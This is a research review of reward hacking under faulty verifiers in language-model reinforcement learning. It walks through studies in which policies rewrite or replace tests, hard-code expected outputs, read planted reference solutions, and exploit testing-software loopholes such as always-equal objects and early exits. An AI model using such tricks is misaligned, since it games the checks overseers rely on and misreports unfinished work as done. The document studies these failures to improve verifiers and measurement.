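Egashira and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They set the difficulty so that both models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with rewards from the exact checker.

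Earlier studies mostly simulated random verifier errors and concluded that errors only slow training. Real programs make *systematic* errors, which depend on what the output contains, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tested both random and systematic errors. After 500 training steps, they gave each policy 16 attempts at each of 500 new problems. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct.

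| Fault in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
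| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did fairly little harm, because right answers still received a higher average reward than wrong ones. Systematic false negatives were mild too, because the policies learned to write their answers without the bracket, and the verifier then judged them correctly. Egashira and colleagues class both cases as delayed learning. That seems generous for OLMo3-7B with random rejections, which ended 13.5 points behind the clean run. More training might have closed the gap, but the run ended too soon to tell.

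Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Runs that rewarded near-right answers or the word "Certainly" got stuck at a middling level. Training compared each output's reward with the average for the same problem, so once every output passed, the policy had nothing left to learn from.

The word "python" had a much worse effect. The policies wrote something resembling Python code, followed by an invented printout of its result, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. In one example the right answer was 79.637, and the policy answered −33.0534. The stalls and the collapse also appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

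### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

The verifier's error rate before training does not determine which of these outcomes follows. Egashira and colleagues showed this with 51 further runs of OLMo3-7B, each rewarding any output that contained a particular three-word phrase. Two of the phrases, "to the result" and "reason step by", each appeared in about an eighth of outputs before training. Rewarding the first led to a plateau with 68% of answers right, but rewarding the second left 2% right, because the policy kept repeating its instructions instead of answering.

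The team explains the difference with a quantity called *conditional advantage*. For each output, they took the exact checker's score, subtracted the average score for that problem and divided by the standard deviation. If two of four outputs are right, for example, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. They then averaged these values over all outputs containing the phrase. "To the result" had a conditional advantage of 0.27, since it tends to occur in the middle of correct arithmetic. "Reason step by" had −0.13. Common phrases led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rarer phrases with a negative value tended to disappear before they did any harm.

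This makes the outcome more predictable, but the calculation needs the exact checker and also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it. Accepting near-right answers had only stalled the other two models, but it made this one collapse at almost every tolerance the team tried. Auditing the verifier alone therefore can't fully determine how much harm the verifier will do.

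The harm also depended on how consistently the fault operated. When the verifier rewarded "python" in only half of the outputs that contained it, training was close to normal. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. Test suites and answer checkers mostly give the same verdict on the same output every time, so their errors resemble the most harmful version of this experiment, in which the verifier always rewarded "python".

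*Wrong the Same Way* uses an even smaller task to isolate another factor, how many problems share the same accepted wrong answer. The task has 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and only 100 possible answers, "00" to "99", so a program can list the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The experiment varied how many problems shared that wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate.

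Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% over ten runs, with a median of 11% and one run at 56%, and accuracy reached only 84%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

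This happens because all the problems train the same weights. If one problem accepts a given wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely on every problem, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network. Two equally large repairs to a verifier can lead to accuracies 38 points apart, but the difference was 8 points at the learning rate that the experiment's own selection rule would have chosen.

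### Reasons for an access decision

The access-control study, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, scores explanations, so its task is closer to those that people usually give to learned judges. A rule-based policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the number of earlier violations. A 4-billion-parameter language model explains the decision in a few sentences, and a program then extracts the features that the explanation cites.

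A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal set that is cited. Suppose a request fails only because the user is an intern and the destination is public. Citing those two features scores 1. Citing all ten features gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, for a score of 0.33.

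One of the faulty verifiers checked whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient but did not check precision, so citing all ten features always satisfied it. After 150 training steps, the policy averaged 0.940 on this verifier across 96 requests from rule sets outside training, while its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, citing an average of 7.5 features, up from 6.0. A second run ended with a lower exact score, 0.639. Policies trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average, so most of the gap between them and the policies trained on the faulty verifier was missed improvement. The first run's fall below its starting score was only 0.064, a little over twice its standard error.

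Other faults had different effects:

- A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision gave full marks almost immediately. In 137 of 150 steps, all outputs in the group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing. The exact score ended at 0.714.
- Random errors in reading the cited features reduced the final score to between 0.64 and 0.82, depending on how frequent they were.
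- A verifier with one rule missing from its copy of the policy scored explanations far too low, but mostly ranked them correctly. Its two runs ended at 0.875 and 0.840, close to training on the exact score.

The last case fits the earlier point about constant errors, since a verifier can be badly wrong about levels and still teach well.

### Forecasting damage before training

Before training, the study tested each verifier on prepared explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. The main measure was *selection error*, the share of pairs with different exact scores in which the faulty verifier rated the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect verifier scores 0 and a coin flip scores 0.5. The verifier that checked only the decision scored 0.504, because most explanations, good or bad, stated the right decision. The verifier that ignored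 padding scored 0.208.

The audit also recorded whether a verifier scored explanations too high on average (*optimistic*) or too low (*pessimistic*). Combined with a short pilot run, it led to a simple formula for the damage, meaning the final exact score of the control runs minus that of the run in question:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which the policy could learn something because rewards within a group differed. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first padding run, s = 0.209 and u = 0.547, so the formula predicts damage of 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. The formula did worse for the verifier that checked only the decision, predicting 0.07 when the damage was 0.16.

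The formula was fitted after these runs finished, so the close match for the padding run is weak evidence. A replication with new software and hardware, covering two models and several training set-ups, was a stronger test. The padding verifier did damage in all ten replication runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error.

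The size of the damage did not replicate. It was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the fitted β for optimistic verifiers dropped from 1.81 to 0.565. Five attempts to explain the difference, with predictions registered in advance, failed. The audit therefore seems useful for predicting the kind of failure, but not its severity.

The study also tested its trained models on real, publicly available access policies. The model that had learned to pad still padded, with a recall of 0.965 and one of the lowest precisions. But it had the highest F1 score of the six models compared, at 0.779, although the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. Ranking the models by F1 would therefore have put the hacked model first. Computing F1 exactly cannot establish whether it is a good measure of an explanation, which is a question about the specification.

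### Rules that should survive renaming

The experimenters in the access-control study built the faults, whereas *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a weakness that an ordinary checker already had. Each task describes a set of trains, some travelling east and some west, and the model has to find a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only the labels, so it also accepts the kind of list that Gupta and Joshi describe: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on.

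The stricter checker gives every train and car a new name and applies the same output again. A rule about red cars still works because the colours have not changed, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more.

The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy was rewarded by the usual checker. Its scores on the two checkers rose together until about step 250, then separated sharply as the usual checker's score kept climbing and the stricter checker's score levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points. The other copy was rewarded by the stricter checker, and no gap appeared. Each condition seems to have had only one run.

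The renaming check detects only outputs that refer to individual trains or cars by name. If an output names none, renaming cannot change the verdict, so the two checkers must agree. Suppose a policy described each eastbound train by its full combination of colours, lengths and loads, and joined the descriptions with "or". The output would still list the trains one by one, but both checkers would accept it as long as no westbound train matched. The gap would stay at zero because both checkers would give the same false positive. The stricter checker is therefore a good reference for detecting the use of names, but it doesn't fully define what counts as a general rule.

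Helff and colleagues also counted such shortcuts in existing models, using 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, mostly on the harder tasks. The models trained without RLVR took none. The team concludes that shortcuts are specific to RLVR, but two of the three Olmo models with RLVR also took none, and OpenAI has not published how it trained its models. The training experiment is better evidence that a weak checker can cause shortcuts.

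### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the policy can tamper with the training verifier. The policy must combine all the numbers it is given to reach a given target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is never used in training, is 1 only if the solution reaches the original target with the original numbers. The policy can therefore earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the puzzle.

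The goal of one puzzle is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. One solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model wrote that its search had found nothing, then replaced the test with a function that always returns "true". Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to cheat and, before repeating reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these turned out to be cheats. Several of the models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated the most, ending up cheating on 96% of puzzles, and its true reward collapsed as its proxy reward rose.

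When the team removed the cheating examples, at most a few hundred out of more than 15,000, and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. The verifier and its loophole were the same in both runs, which is more evidence that the damage depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

Among the models that cheated, the true reward dropped in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B but levelled off in the two that learned to cheat without any examples.

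### Planted exploits

In the puzzle task, a program can detect cheating because it can also check whether an answer is right. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) detects cheating without judging the answer. It adds a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and plants exploits in it, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. A program records whenever a model uses one. Across four kinds of exploit, the average rate of use ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and most models cheated more as the games got harder.

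Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic programming and system-administration tasks. They placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and monitored every attempt to open them. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks, and a general instruction to avoid exploits reduced this to 15.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the same instruction.

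The terminal study describes its detector as sound but not complete. Every access in these records happened, but cheating by other means goes unrecorded, so the rates are lower bounds. It is less certain that every access should count as cheating. The folder's README explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

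Planted exploits provide a gold standard for detecting one kind of cheating, but not for measuring correctness. The detector flags a model that copies the reference solution, even though its output is correct, and does not flag an honest model that gets the task wrong. In an overoptimisation experiment, the detector could show that cheating was increasing, but a second program would have to measure whether the share of correct outputs was falling. Both studies also tested finished models, so they do not show how results change over training.

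### How the curves compare with those from learned gold models

Closed tasks produce declines and plateaus like those found with learned gold models, so neither shape is an artefact of using a network as gold. They can also produce more extreme results, as in the "python" runs, which ended far below where they had started, with almost no right answers.

The closed tasks also suggest that the exact score levels off when a policy can use a trick and still give the right answer, and falls when the trick replaces the work. A policy can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but one that rewrites the test has no need to solve the puzzle, and one that invents a printout has stopped calculating. The train experiment may be an intermediate case. If the policy mostly listed labels on tasks that it could not have solved anyway, as the counts for existing models suggest, it had few right answers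 to lose. A gold curve can therefore stay flat even when there is a great deal of reward hacking.

Nobody appears to have fitted a scaling law like the one found by Gao and colleagues using a program as the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues, whose law is among the most recent, still used a learned gold model. The closest equivalent is the damage formula from the access-control study, but it relates the loss after a fixed number of steps to a property of the verifier. It does not describe how the gold score changes with the amount of optimisation, and its coefficients did not hold when the software changed.

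The existing closed-task curves would be hard to use for such a fit. Most plot the score against training steps instead of KL divergence, and a faulty program has no equivalent of the proxy's size. Training learned proxies of different sizes on an exact checker's verdicts would avoid the second problem and doesn't look especially difficult.

### Are these tasks too simple?

The obvious objection is that nobody needs a language model to add decimals, and that faults such as rewarding the word "python" are artificial. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers may have several interacting faults that depend on the problem as well as the output. *Wrong the Same Way* used a network with about 100,000 parameters and taught it the wrong answers beforehand. The strongest support for the objection is the failed replication in the access-control study. If the size of the damage changes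 when the same task runs on different software, there is little reason to expect the same size in software engineering.

Even so, the error is known only in closed tasks. When a policy's score on a test suite drops, the cause could be worse code, an unusual style that the suite rejects, or a fault that the suite shares with the training verifier. In the sums, the exact checker rules out all three. A single counterexample from a closed task can also refute a general claim. The "python" runs, however artificial, show that verifier errors can do more than slow learning down.

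There is some direct evidence that cheating transfers between tasks. After training on the number puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues gave their models ordinary Python exercises with up to three visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that involved cheating, for example by returning the expected values directly, had risen from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder exercises it was 14%. The models had learned to rewrite tests in the puzzles but wrote answers to fit the tests in the exercises, so the tendency carried over even though the method changed. Outside the closed task, the team could no longer measure cheating exactly and had to use another language model as a monitor, whose agreement with human labels was only moderate to good.

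This shows that behaviour can transfer, but not that the curves do. The reasonable use of closed tasks is to find out which kinds of failure exist and what to look for elsewhere. For example, rewriting the test file works on every puzzle, whereas a gap in a test suite usually helps with only one task. If the pattern in *Wrong the Same Way* holds for large models, an experimenter should worry more about loopholes in the testing software than about the same number of scattered gaps in the tests. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on a real language model and test suite.

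## What do hidden tests show when visible tests are the target?

Experiments on ordinary programming have studied both scattered gaps in the tests and loopholes in the testing software. In each experiment, researchers use one test suite as the target and score the results with a stricter one.

A program has been overoptimised only if its hidden-test score stalls or falls while its visible-test score rises. The gap between the two scores is not enough to show this. If a program passes 90% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the 20-point gap may have opened during optimisation, or it may have been there from the start because the hidden tests are harder. Even a widening gap is not conclusive. If the visible score rises from 50% to 100% while the hidden score rises from 30% to 60%, the gap doubles even though the program now passes twice as many hidden tests.

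### Resampling until the tests pass

An early version of this design involved no training. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a simple method for getting better code from a weak model, drawing solutions until one passes the available tests. They selected solutions with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then scored them with the longer HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites.

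False positives put a ceiling on this method. Suppose a model solves a task with probability t, and the tests accept every right solution and a share a of the wrong ones. An accepted solution is then right with probability

t / (t + (1 − t)a).

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some solution passes the visible tests, but it doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. If 10% of wrong solutions pass, accuracy can't exceed 94% for a model that is right 60% of the time, or 71% for one that is right 20% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where accepted solutions from weaker models failed the longer test suites more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

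Accuracy levelled off in these experiments but did not fall. The share of returned solutions that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because the model solved the easy tasks early and only hard ones remained. The curves turned down only when the team subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution. When that penalty was four times the value of a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

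Stroebl and colleagues assumed that any solution that passed the longer suite was correct, and noted that the true gaps would be larger if some of these solutions were wrong. They also noted that some tasks don't specify how to handle unusual inputs, so the longer suite can reject a reasonable solution. They expected this to affect weaker and stronger models similarly but did not test it. Rejecting correct solutions makes the measured gaps too large, and a later audit found that MBPP+ often does this.

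### Training on three tests or a hundred

Rajan's audit showed that many test suites accept wrong code, but not what happens when a model trains on them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang studied this by training copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, in runs of 400 steps. In five runs, outputs were rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. In five otherwise identical runs, they were rewarded for passing the additional tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored all the trained models on 292 other tasks, using only the additional tests.

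The policies trained on the stricter tests did better than those trained on the weak tests by 0.20 percentage points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Both figures are well below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had fixed in advance, so training on the weak tests did little measurable harm. However, the policies improved on the original model by only 2 to 3 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a substantial part of the gain.

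The two rewards differed much more on the training tasks, where the weak tests paid out 8.4 points more than the strict ones. In the runs with weak tests, about 59% of outputs passed MBPP's tests and 50% passed both suites. The remaining 8.8% earned the reward but failed the larger suite. (The paper once describes this 8.8% as a share of rewarded outputs, but its other figures fit only a share of all outputs.)

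If these outputs were a sign of overoptimisation, they should have become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded outputs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In two other small models, the share stayed flat or fell slightly. It did not grow in new 800-step runs with those two models either, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

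The visible and hidden scores were almost nine points apart but showed no sign of overoptimisation. The weak tests accepted mistakes that the model was already making, and training did not make those mistakes more common. Zhang could even predict where they would occur by drawing 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and measuring what share of the accepted ones failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded outputs that failed the larger suite during training.

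The weak tests could have misled training. The policy learned by comparing eight outputs for the same task. In 12% of the groups where at least one output passed the weak tests, the larger suite rejected all the passing outputs, so the whole reward went to apparently wrong code. But a gap in one task's tests rarely helps the policy pass another task's tests. This fits the experiment with the small multiplication network, in which wrong answers that differed from problem to problem mostly disappeared.

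An average over all tasks could hide harm to the tasks with the weakest tests. On the held-out tasks with the weakest tests, Zhang found a loss of 1.6 points for the first model and a gain of 1.4 points for the second. Neither result is strong, and the paper limits its conclusions to small models, short tasks and short training runs.

### Errors in the reference suite

The same study also checked the reference itself. Zhang examined all 2,821 outputs from the first model that had earned the reward from the weak tests and failed the larger suite. Only 1,342 of them (48%) contained code that the audit could verify as wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the rejected outputs cluster in certain tasks. Apart from a small number of unresolved cases, the audit traced the other rejections to four causes:

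- The additional tests themselves were wrong and rejected correct code.
- A test used an input that the task rules out, such as an empty list where the task promises at least one number.
- The output followed a different convention from the reference solution.
- The code exceeded a limit on time or other resources.

Wrong code therefore accounted for about half of the 8.8-point gap, and the way MBPP+ tests the code accounted for most of the rest. As a rough estimate, MBPP+ rejected 8% of the correct outputs that had passed MBPP's own tests. This false-negative rate assumes that every output that passed both suites was correct, and that every rejected output the audit did not find wrong was correct too.

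An error of this size matters much less when we compare two policies than when we compare two suites. It lowers both policies' scores by a similar amount, so the held-out difference of 0.20 points is probably close to correct. In the comparison between suites, however, it more than doubled the apparent number of wrong outputs that the weak tests had rewarded.

The result also depended on how thoroughly Zhang looked for faults in the tests. Under the first set of rules for classifying the rejected outputs, 69% counted as wrong. Later versions covered more faults in the tests, and the figure fell to 60% and then 48%. Each new rule could only lower the figure, so the true share may be lower still. Stopping after the first version would have made MBPP+ seem considerably more reliable.

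A small number of tasks with faulty tests must have produced many of the wrongful rejections, because an average of 81% of the rejected outputs were wrong when each task counts equally, compared with 48% when each output counts equally. Repairing those tasks would improve the reference a good deal. The audit could not find errors that both suites shared, a limitation it has in common with discrepant resolution in medicine.

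### Hidden tests that combine features

An MBPP solution is only a few lines long. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave much larger tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, then improves its program over many rounds.

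The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test may use all three in one query. The measure is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests passed. Zhao and colleagues call Δ the *reward hacking gap*. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a genuine solution should pass both suites.

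Nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for bigger programs. The paper's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, while the main text gives 27. According to the main text, this figure describes the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of the gaps exceed, so the typical gap may not grow as fast. Code size also leaves most of the variation unexplained, with an R² of 0.21.

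One run on the C compiler task is a clear case of overoptimisation. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line program that did no compiling. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table, and the new program looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher, just as best-of-n selects whichever sample the proxy scores highest.

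### Gaming the tests or failing the task

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate reward hacking, although it counts towards their reward hacking gap.

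An imperfect program can easily have a large gap between its visible and hidden test scores without any gaming. Suppose each feature works in 95% of its uses, failures are independent, each visible test uses one feature, and each hidden test combines five. The program will pass 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the hidden ones. If larger programs combine more features, the gap will also grow with program size, even if no agent games a test.

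Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, which also points to inability. The resampling formula gives the same result without any gaming, because a weaker model produces more wrong solutions for each right one, and some of those wrong solutions pass the tests. This isn't decisive, because a model that cannot do a task may have more to gain from cheating. In the train puzzles, the shortcuts also appeared mostly on harder tasks.

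For comparison, the model Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler outside the benchmark, under human supervision, with the test suite of the established compiler GCC as the target. Although nobody had optimised this compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the gap came from 61 hidden tests in which a compiler must reject an invalid program, such as one that uses `break` outside a loop. The compiler accepted many of these programs.

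Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because GCC's tests had checked only valid programs. That may be a fair criticism of how the compiler was developed, but it also means that a gap of 14.5 points can exist before anyone optimises against the visible tests. Agents that did optimise against them typically had much larger gaps, with a median of 55 points under one search method, so the baseline does not explain the whole gap.

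In the most informative experiment, Zhao and colleagues made the visible suite harder by adding tests that combined features, and kept the hidden suite the same. If the agents were able to build a working system but had no incentive to, the gap between visible and hidden scores should have shrunk. On the database task it did, from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The agents therefore seem to have lacked the incentive on some tasks and the ability on others.

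Khalifa and colleagues say explicitly that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Two of their examples show why:

- One exercise asks for the largest number smaller than n that divides n. The visible tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. A policy wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment saying that this was to make the test pass.
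- Another exercise asks how long a series of attacks keeps a target poisoned. The policy wrote a general method that miscounts when attacks overlap. It passed because the visible tests contained no overlapping attacks.

Both programs are wrong but pass the visible tests, and only the function that always returns 1 games those tests. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes SpecBench's gap, which compares test results, from direct observation of hard-coded answers or altered tests.

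This objection is serious for counting cheating but less so for measuring overoptimisation, which depends on scores, not motives. Honest mistakes can also cause overoptimisation if the search increasingly selects programs that contain them. An experimenter needs to know how the hidden score changes as the search continues.

### The effect of a longer search

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after each step of the search and found that it never closed. In several settings it widened, especially among the worst runs, although one search method kept the typical gap fairly steady. Searching for longer was therefore not a reliable way to reduce it. But they plotted the gap and not the hidden score, so these curves cannot show whether the programs got worse. The gap could have widened while the hidden score was still rising.

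An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, has the same limitation. In one experiment, agents tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run a single operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. The share of tasks with a visible improvement was higher than the share with a hidden improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100 steps.

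The study counts a kernel as reward hacking if it runs faster on its own but training does not speed up, or if the hidden evaluation fails. This seems too strict, because if a kernel accounts for 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 1%, which measurement noise could hide. Some of these agents may have done what the specification asked.

### Why a random split adds little

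Hiding some of the existing tests takes less work than writing a second suite. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used this approach on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems. It withheld a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to 10. The agents could read and edit the remaining tests, so it was easy to cheat.

The team tested three commercial coding agents and reviewed suspicious solutions by hand. On the 145 problems without known faults, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Two were reward hacks. The other three were *heuristic* solutions, which use a shortcut that works on many inputs without solving the problem in general. Such a solution might search thoroughly when the input is small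 and return 0 when it is large, because 0 is usually right.

Three more heuristic solutions passed every hidden test. The hidden tests also could not help with hacks that had already failed the visible tests, as happened in two of the three cases where Claude Code hard-coded answers on these problems. Gabor and colleagues also had language models judge the code, and found that the hidden tests added very little to these judgements. They manually reviewed mainly the solutions that one of their methods had flagged, so they could have missed cheating that none of the methods caught.

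The four honest attempts that failed the hidden tests were false alarms only if the tests are used to detect cheating. As a measure of correctness, the tests gave the correct result if speed was part of the task. The heuristic solutions that passed are a bigger problem for a gold standard, because they are wrong but pass both the visible and the hidden tests.

A random split makes such shared false positives likely. Suppose a problem has 30 tests and the experimenter hides 9 of them. If none of the 30 tests exposes a certain mistake, neither set can detect it. If exactly one does, there is a 30% chance that it is hidden. If two do, the chance that both are hidden is 8%, and for three it is 2%. Otherwise, at least one visible test exposes the mistake and the agent can correct it. The hidden tests therefore add information mainly about mistakes that very few tests expose.

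Hiding tests at random works much better against memorised answers than against blind spots that the visible and hidden tests share. A program that stores the outputs for the visible inputs has nothing to return for the hidden ones, so almost any new test will catch it. To find a shared blind spot, someone has to write tests of a different kind, as Zhao and colleagues did when they combined features.

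*EvilGenie* also shows how false negatives in the visible tests can cause cheating. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. The exact rates are uncertain because so few problems were ambiguous, but the difference is large.

### Loopholes that work on every task

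*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) studied a fault in the testing software. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that defining a function with the same name in its own code would replace the real one.

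The gold score came from the full set of LeetCode tests, which the model's code could not replace. A solution counted as a reward hack if it passed the model's own version of `run_tests()` but failed the real tests. Some of these versions checked nothing, and others printed the results without comparing them with the right answers.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, 79% of its responses to new problems were reward hacks, compared with about 0% for models trained without the loophole. The evaluation also varied the function's name, so the models had learned more than just to write "run_tests".

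The gap is easier to interpret here than in SpecBench because harder hidden tests can't explain it. The real `run_tests()` contained the same tests as the gold standard, so a solution could earn the reward and fail the gold tests only by replacing the function. The hacking also resulted from training, since it was almost absent at the start. Late in some runs, hacks replaced some correct solutions, so the gold score fell while the proxy score rose.

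Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report a full curve for a larger model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems, using an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. In one, the program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. Another ends the test run early, and the third changes a configuration file of the testing software. The gold score came from a complete suite on which these tricks failed. The score on each suite was the average share of tests passed.

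The proxy score rose to 0.86, while the gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with a learned gold model, but here test suites provided both scores and the programming tasks were realistic. The fall is far too large for ordinary errors in a test suite to explain. About 65% of outputs eventually passed at least 80% of the proxy tests while passing fewer than 10% of the gold tests.

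When Beigi and colleagues blocked any two of the three loopholes partway through training, the policy switched to the third. Within 60 steps, it was using that loophole in 49% to 61% of its outputs, depending on which one was left open.

These results fit the hypothesis from the closed tasks. The effect of the scattered gaps in MBPP's tests did not grow, while loopholes that worked on every problem became dominant within 100 to 200 steps. However, the experiments also used different models and tasks, and the loopholes were far easier to exploit than a missing test case. A proper test would train the same model on the same tasks with each kind of fault, starting from the same false-positive rate.

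### Good outputs from a policy that has learned to cheat

A gold score measures the outputs a policy produces under the current conditions, so it does not show what the policy would do if those conditions changed. Beigi and colleagues tested this by basing the reward on the gold suite from about step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks. The hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and honest solutions that passed both suites recovered to nearly half of all outputs.

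After 80 steps, the original reward was restored. Hacking returned to 25% of outputs within 22 steps, whereas the original model had taken 164 steps to reach that level. Just before the switch, the policy would have looked recovered to anyone checking only the gold score.

The model could also still recognise the tricks. Throughout the experiment, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. Shortly before the change to the gold reward, it answered all three questions well for 74% of the solutions. After the change, hacking almost disappeared, but this figure stayed at about 73%. When the team gave random rewards instead, the figure fell back to about 15%.

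A good code reviewer should also get these questions right, so recognising a trick doesn't show that the policy is inclined to use it. The comparison between 22 and 164 steps also has a weakness, because the policy had already trained on programming problems for about 260 steps when the old reward returned, which might have made any loophole easier to find. A better comparison would be with a policy trained on the gold reward from the beginning and then moved to the faulty one. Still, the policy went back to the loopholes so quickly that it seems likely it had kept much of what it had learned about them.

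*Steering RL Training* found a similar difference between results and behaviour. Hacks made up 79% of responses, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. These correct solutions rightly pass the gold tests. But the model tried to interfere with its own evaluation in 93% of responses, which no measure of correctness would reveal.

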